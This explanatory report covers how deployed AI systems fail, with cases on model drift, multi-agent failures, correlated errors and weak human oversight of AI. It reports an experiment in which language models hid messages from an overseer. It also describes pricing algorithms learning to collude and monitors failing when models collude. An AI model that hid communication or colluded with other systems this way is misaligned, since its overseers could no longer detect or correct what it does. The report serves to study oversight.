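The alerts are still a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours, although muting repeat alerts would reduce the total. The alerts may also have made the model seem more accurate than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert might prompt them to do so. The prediction would then seem correct because of the alert, which is the reverse of Ansari's problem. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch to the new version.

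By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to test the model locally and say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without local testing. Developers often have no plan for later checks either. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the health care AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for surveillance after deployment.

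### Five years of a risk score for veterans

A model's setting can also change over time, even if the model stays in the same place. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US military, uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied one version, trained on data from 2016, to records from 2016 to 2021. The records contained 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, with known outcomes.

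The study treated the top tenth of patients by risk score as high-risk. Precision, the share of this group who were admitted to hospital or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the algorithm produced about 18,300 extra false positives. Precision was stable up to the December 2018 scores, then fell to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes the study measured in March 2020. About two-thirds of the decline had therefore happened when the COVID-19 pandemic was just beginning. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both the first and last years because most patients were at low risk and the algorithm still classified them correctly. The AUC was also stable.

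Precision seems to have fallen mostly because the base rate, the share of all patients who went into hospital or died, fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The algorithm caught about 48% of these patients in both the first and last years, but it always puts a tenth of all patients in the high-risk group, so a smaller share of that group went on to be hospitalised or die. If it had caught exactly the same proportion in both years, its precision would still have fallen to about 14.4%.

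Nineteen inputs also shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory results. A test for changes in the inputs would probably have detected these shifts, but it could have led engineers to fix the wrong thing. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs they had linked to the drift, its performance declined just as much.

The relationship between illness and hospital admission may have changed. Kolla and colleagues mention quarantine as a possible reason for fewer admissions, though it cannot explain much of the drop up to March 2020. A veteran who was ill enough for hospital in early 2021 but stayed at home would count as a false positive, even if the algorithm had judged the illness correctly.

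The errors affected a measure that managers use to track care. The share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit hardly changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But the proportion of false positives among those who received a visit rose from 61% to 69%.

### The San Francisco power cut

The performance of the veterans' algorithm declined over about two years. For Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, conditions changed within hours on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some of the taxis stopped at the edge of a junction with their hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

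Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A car may also request confirmation from remote staff before it crosses. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Dark signals were a familiar input, but the number of cars meeting one at the same time had changed, which a test of a single car would not have reproduced. Because the cars also shared one support team, the power cut affected the whole fleet and its human backup together.

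Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how suddenly a queue can form. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute, 35 a minute cause little delay. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

City officials urged residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The company also said it was revising the confirmation checks to suit the current size of its fleet.

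## How AI systems fail together

In the San Francisco power cut, many copies of one system caused trouble by sending requests for help at the same time. NIST lists the other AI systems that a system interacts with as a source of risk, and such interactions can cause failures in four ways. An error can pass down a chain of systems, systems can amplify each other's behaviour, several can fail at once because they share a model or data, and systems that should compete can cooperate instead.

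*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents (AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions) by what the agents are trying to achieve. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should not, as when sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

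| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | The bed system receives a rating but not the age of the readings behind it |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link changes the whole group | A new triage version rates patients slightly higher and fills beds in four linked hospitals |
| Selection pressures | Training or buyers' choices favour bad behaviour | Hospitals keep buying whichever assistant reports the shortest waits |
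| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Two hospitals' systems keep redirecting the same ambulances to each other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises | Neither hospital lends spare beds, because neither can count on getting them back |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Booking, bed and billing agents together steer costly patients elsewhere |
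| Multi-agent security | Interaction opens new routes for attack | An attacker takes over the booking agent, whose messages the bed system accepts |

The factors overlap, and some failures have little to do with goals. An agent that makes a mistake can do a lot of damage if other agents rely on its work.

### Errors passed down a chain

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would need each step to work about 99.99% of the time. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test a single step about 30,000 times without a failure to be confident that it is that reliable.

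This calculation is too pessimistic for a system that can notice and repair its errors. But errors can become harder to notice as they pass from one part of the system to the next. In the triage example, the hospital's records included the date of the old blood pressure reading. The model received only the number, and the bed system received only a rating of two, so anyone checking the bed system would have seen no sign of a problem.

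Something similar happens between language models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that settled on a confident probability because later stages never checked whether the earlier stages' evidence had any substance.

When agents read each other's messages, an error can also spread from one agent to another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this like the spread of an infection. Let β be how readily an agent adopts an error from another, δ the rate at which agents drop it, and λ a measure of how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which). The error initially spreads to more agents if βλ is greater than δ.

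Suppose five agents each have β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. If all five read one another, λ is 4, so βλ is 0.4, which is above δ, and the error spreads. If four of them communicate only through the fifth, λ is 2, so βλ is 0.2, which is below δ, and the error dies out. The agents are equally reliable in both cases. The model closely matched experiments with several layouts, but the researchers had fitted its parameters to those experiments, so it may be less accurate for a new system.

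A central agent can also check the others' work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites an error-amplification factor of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. In the paper's own analysis, this factor is the system's probability of failure divided by a single agent's. If checking explained the whole difference, the coordinator would be catching about three-quarters of the errors. But a coordinator can also pass its own errors to all the other agents.

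### What goes wrong in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is the best-known catalogue of these failures. It covers 1,642 traces (full logs of a run) from seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and general office-style work. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

The researchers built and applied their taxonomy in three stages:

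1. Six experts read 150 traces from five of the frameworks and noted every kind of failure they saw, without a list prepared in advance. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.
2. Three experts separately labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, and the team revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.
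3. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, using the definitions and some worked examples. In a test against the experts' labels it reached a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked.

The result was 14 types of failure in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Category | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
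| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The other five types each account for less than 3%. One is withholding information. In an example from the study, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username required. The supervisor did not ask, and the two repeatedly failed to log in. In another run, a team of agents wrote a chess program and approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. None of the agents checked it against the rules of chess, and the program was unusable.

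Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone will not solve these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. They have some evidence from ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. With the same underlying model, success rose by 9.4% when the agent playing the chief executive got the final say, and by 15.6% when the researchers added a check against the overall goal. But the traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. We can therefore infer little about current systems from the failure rates, though the categories will probably stay useful for longer.

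Rare types of failure take a lot of data to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the detailed types, and even a sample of 500 missed about 5% of them. The rarest types included agents giving in to each other and agents refusing to revise a wrong answer. A deployer that reviews a few dozen failed runs could easily conclude that its agents never fail in these ways.

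### Feedback loops

An error in a chain travels one way, but in a feedback loop a system's output returns to it as input through another system. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing bots on Amazon that in 2011 set prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

Simple pricing rules can produce a runaway price. Suppose one bot always charges 25% more than its rival, and the other always charges 1% less. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24. A $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds, or about two months if the bots update once a day. If the first bot charged only 0.5% more, the multiplier would be below 1 and the price would slowly fall. Neither seller can predict the outcome from its own rule alone, because it depends on the product of both bots' multipliers.

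A much more serious loop ran through US financial markets during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. It involved ordinary trading algorithms, which were much simpler than today's AI agents. Staff of the two federal market regulators published the official findings that September, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary.

Markets were already falling that afternoon, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, though selling that many had taken it more than five hours in an earlier large sale.

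High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, probably bought the first batch. They soon began to sell again. With too few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume without adding lasting demand. The fund's algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If volume had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 contracts a minute, for example, the 9% rule would have doubled the fund's sales from 3,600 to 7,200 a minute, even if no new investor had wanted to buy.

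The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any trades. An auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and began to recover soon after.

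The pause very likely ended the fall, though one event isn't enough to prove it. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so its sales alone cannot explain the crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

Other pauses made things worse. When prices plunged, many trading firms' systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers while the firms' customers kept sending sell orders. Some market makers left only placeholder quotes, which nobody expected to use, so some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The five-second pause worked better partly because it stopped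 buying and selling at the same time.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every account to compare trading in the E-mini, a stock index futures contract, on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash with trading on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. Monitoring each of these firms for unusual behaviour might therefore have revealed little.

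### Correlated failure

Deployers often use a second AI system to check the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if they tend to miss the same faults, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here *p* is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The first term is the share of faults that both would miss by coincidence, and the second is the share added by their shared weaknesses. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%, of faults.

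If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 550 out of 10,000 faults would get past both, compared with 100 if the checkers were independent. The second checker would still catch 90% of all faults, but only 45% of those the first one missed, which are the ones it was added to catch. The relative effect of correlation grows as checkers get better. If each misses 1% of faults, the same correlation makes joint misses about 50 times as common as they would be with independent checkers.

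When two models share an input and that input is wrong, their errors can have a correlation close to 1. Models can also share errors because they learned from similar data or with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Pairs from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

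This measure matters because a deployer who compares two models' answers will notice an error only if the answers differ. It is different from ρ, which depends on whether the models fail on the same questions.

Random guessing is also a fairly weak baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on them more often than chance too. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of them. When that happens, the official answer is worth checking.

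Newer results point the same way:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models from seven families as a panel of judges. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

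A standard formula shows why adding judges helps so little. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and a thousand would be worth less than 2.6.

Shared failures can affect people who never use the systems. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would have gotten none. Not all of the difference is error, since every firm had the same job description and some applicants were presumably a poor fit for it. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other chances of an interview.

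Shared components can also link organisations that have no other connection. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), points out that a fault in a shared model, data source or update channel can reach many operators at once. A map of power lines and pipes would not show these links. Two neighbouring hospitals, for example, may rely on each other to take patients in an emergency. If both run the same triage model, one faulty update could disrupt both at the same time.

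### Collusion and unplanned coordination

Systems can also fail together because each adapts to the other. For example, suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €100. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and its sales rise to 1,600 litres, it earns €128 a day until the other responds. If the other uses pricing software, it can match the cut within minutes, and both stations then sell 1,000 litres at 8 cents and earn €80. A pricing algorithm that learns from experience may therefore learn that price cuts reduce profit, and keep prices high. This can happen without the algorithm communicating with its rival or its developer intending it.

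Pricing algorithms seem to have learned to collude in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted them from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, which they take as strong evidence of learned collusion. The evidence is indirect because it comes from prices rather than a record of an agreement, and algorithms may collude without making one.

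Language models can also communicate in secret. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, though nobody had trained them to do it. The older GPT-2 could not do it. The researchers had told the models to try, so the experiment measured ability, not inclination. Several proposals for keeping AI safe use one model to monitor another, and they fail if the two collude.

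Investigators would also have trouble deciding what counts as collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language models in simulated markets, lists several open problems, including agents that can change identity and the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. For example, agents for two delivery companies could cooperate to their customers' benefit by sharing a van, or collude at their expense by dividing up the city so that each company has half of it to itself.

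### Why separate tests miss these failures

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will increasingly meet one another. Separate tests can supply figures such as the 99% in the calculation about chains, but most of what matters in this section depends on how systems behave together. Each of the two checkers scores 90% in its own test, whether together they miss 1% of faults or 5.5%. A pricing bot tested against fixed prices has no rival to adapt to, and a trading algorithm tested on past data has no effect on the market it trades in.

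*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that information about what happens where components interact also has to reach someone who can act on it.

The obvious remedy is to test systems together, but even twenty systems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The systems may belong to different companies, and each new version makes earlier joint tests less informative. In a market, a company may not know which other systems its own will interact with.

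Models of how errors spread could reduce the work of investigating these failures. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) treats each agent, and each link between agents, as a matrix that enlarges or shrinks an error. By adding up the effects along every route, researchers can predict the final output and compare it with a real run. This method suits a team of agents that one organisation controls. It would be much harder to apply to the Flash Crash, where regulators had to interview trading firms afterwards to learn what the firms' systems had done.

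### Can diverse systems catch each other's errors?

Using more AI systems can also make a process safer, if some of them catch the others' mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes running several agents on each step of a task and taking the answer they agree on.

Majority voting can make the chain much more reliable. Suppose three agents attempt each of the 100 steps, and each is right 99% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.03% of steps, and the whole chain succeeds 97% of the time, compared with 37% for a single agent. If half of all errors instead come from a shared cause that makes all three agents wrong together, the majority is wrong on about 0.5% of steps, and the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Correlation removes most of the benefit, but three agents still do much better than one.

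The results on Colombian law are compatible with this. The vote did worse than the best model, but that can easily happen when models vary in quality. On 98.4% of questions in the same study, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the models did differ in useful ways, and the difficulty was knowing which one to believe. That is easier in programming, where a developer can run the code, than in law, where someone may have to look up the statute.

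The way agents exchange answers can also make them fail together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a case in which agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. A deployer could avoid some of these failures by recording each agent's answer before it sees the others', and by sending disagreements to a person instead of putting them to a vote.

Diversity helps most when the checker uses different information from the system it checks, and choosing a model from another company does not guarantee that. In the triage example, fifteen models reading the same form would all have rated the bleeding man using his blood pressure from the spring. A one-line rule rejecting any reading taken before the patient arrived would have caught the error.

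## How human operators miss failures

Many deployers rely on people to catch their AI systems' errors. In a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). But people find it hard to closely monitor a system that is nearly always right, as psychologists pointed out long before language models existed.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces today's worries about AI agents back to that paper. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency,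 which is relying on the automation, from automation bias, which is adopting its advice without checking independently. They attributed both to how people divide their limited attention.

Operators may check less because checking takes time and each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile, not simply because they are lazy. If a nurse reviews 200 of an AI triage assistant's ratings per shift and one rating in 1,000 is badly wrong, the nurse will see such an error about once every five shifts. With a new version that is ten times as reliable, that becomes about once every 50 shifts, or every ten weeks for someone who works full time.

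The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that better AI can therefore weaken oversight, and that "capability and oversight risk rise together". The first claim is plausible, but the overall risk can still fall. Suppose the nurse misses 20% of the old version's errors and 80% of the new version's. In 100,000 ratings, the old version makes 100 errors, and 20 get past the nurse. The new version makes ten, and eight get past. Patients are safer, even though the nurse catches a much smaller share of the errors. They might not be if the remaining errors were more serious, or if the hospital dropped its other safeguards because it relied on the nurse.

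### Wrong advice in controlled studies

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how well doctors resist bad advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and they could change their own answer.

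The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and only one getting worse. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those 48 (35%) the physician abandoned the correct answer.

When physicians thought that at least one of the cited sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The result is still worrying because these physicians checked the sources, as careful users should, and the check misled them.

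Following such advice can still make sense. Let *a* be the share of questions that CORA gets right, and suppose its errors are unrelated to the physicians' errors. Physicians were wrong 29.2% of the time and adopted correct advice in 64.3% of those cases, so CORA would correct them on 0.292 × 0.643 × *a* of all questions. They were right the other 70.8% of the time and adopted incorrect advice in 35.4% of those cases, so CORA would mislead them on 0.708 × 0.354 × (1 − *a*). These shares are equal when *a* is about 0.57. If CORA is right more often than that, its advice raises accuracy on average, although the physicians remain a poor check on its mistakes.

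The evidence that better explanations help operators catch AI failures is weak. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) conclude from research in several fields that detailed explanations can overload people and so increase automation bias.

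Programmers can also miss failures in code written by AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because their checks were too generic to reveal the problem or because they misread the evidence they found.

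Suppose an agent writes a program that should give a discount on orders of €100 or more, but the program gives it only on orders above €100. If someone tests a few typical orders, the results will be correct. They will see the defect only if they think to try an order of exactly €100, which requires considering how the code might be wrong.

A visible failure can also restore a user's attention. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Silent failures don't alert the user in this way, so a user can keep trusting a system that has already failed several times.

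### Loss of practice

Another interviewee, who generated all their code with AI, said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". The best-known evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it to help find adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after.

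The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so another change, such as in the patients or the workload, may explain the result. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit they could perhaps unlearn quickly. Whether they lost skill or formed this habit, they would be less prepared to take over if the hospital's AI failed.

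### How people supervise coding agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people using an agent must pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate, safe and appropriate. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and after enough requests people develop approval fatigue, which means they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

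Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is weak evidence that users miss bad requests, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. A person can read a plan and disagree with it, and plans come up far less often than requests to run a command.

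Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate to just 89.6%. The testers did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, much as two AI checkers with correlated errors tend to miss the same cases.

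The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers worked in a test environment and had no project to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

Many users had stopped reviewing individual actions. About a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code 750 times did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

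Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users change how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems reasonable, and perhaps better than reading hundreds of requests. But interruptions reveal only the problems that people noticed, and 17% of them happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, not because it had made an error. The study does not show how many failures users let pass, or whether experienced users let fewer pass than beginners.

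People also seem to supervise less when the work is harder to follow. Among businesses and other developers who build on Anthropic's models, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped produce it.

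*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to the rest of the military.

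Schuler's account mentions no check on the chatbot's answer at either of these steps. Much later, when military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, says this happened shortly before the planned interception. Neither account names the officials or explains why they looked again.

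The story rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. If the account is right, people caught the failure only at the last moment, and it gives no reason to think they would reliably catch similar failures.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A raw chatbot answer invites some doubt, but this one looked like any other intelligence report by the time officers received it. Likewise, the triage assistant's rating had reached the bed system with no sign that it was based on an old reading. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns of this kind of error, cautioning that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*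 published it that June, after the incident but before CNN's story.

To correct the error, officers who received the report needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and they needed access to the manifest. Reading the report more carefully would not have been enough. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information from AI.

### The argument of "The Oversight Fallacy"

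Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that putting a person in charge of an agent does not by itself make the agent safe. Oversight needs four things:

- Knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- Observation of what it is doing, including the steps that lead to its output.
- Control over its tools, data and permissions.
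- Intervention in time to stop or correct it.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet companies tend to give users ways to intervene first, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done. As a result, users appear to be in charge but cannot supervise the agent.

Much of the evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used the speeds of a single fly. By chance, those speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the error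 only when they reviewed the agent's method.

Reviewing those steps can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, to name two cities. Someone who watches agents work in real time has to read the same amount in less time.

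Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point. Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that a reviewer may understand one agent's task but miss how a discovery made during it affected another agent's task. Someone has to combine the reviewers' findings and have the authority to act on them.

Passi and Singh want developers to show users the few signs that matter instead of a complete log. One of the biologists, for example, plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs of a walking fly alternate, so if the two lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But even a good sign does not reveal every error. If an agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen when data moves between two programming languages, the plot would still have looked right.

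The report draws on one laboratory, whose scientists were testing agents and had time to investigate. Its evidence is therefore more useful for showing how oversight can fail than for estimating how often it does. An office worker with a deadline would probably have accepted the fruit fly result.

### Do people and AI do better together?

A common reply is that well-designed teams of people and AI outperform either alone. The best evidence is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas, one radiologist read the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones.

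*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI.

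This is strong evidence that AI can make people better at finding cancer. It does not show that people using AI do better than AI alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others, described in *AI Consilium*, did allow that comparison. Doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI by itself. Two earlier trials with GPT-4 also did not show a clear advantage for people using the model over the model alone.

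In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight as a general rule. People mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore AI advice when it would help them most. Himmelreich concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI.

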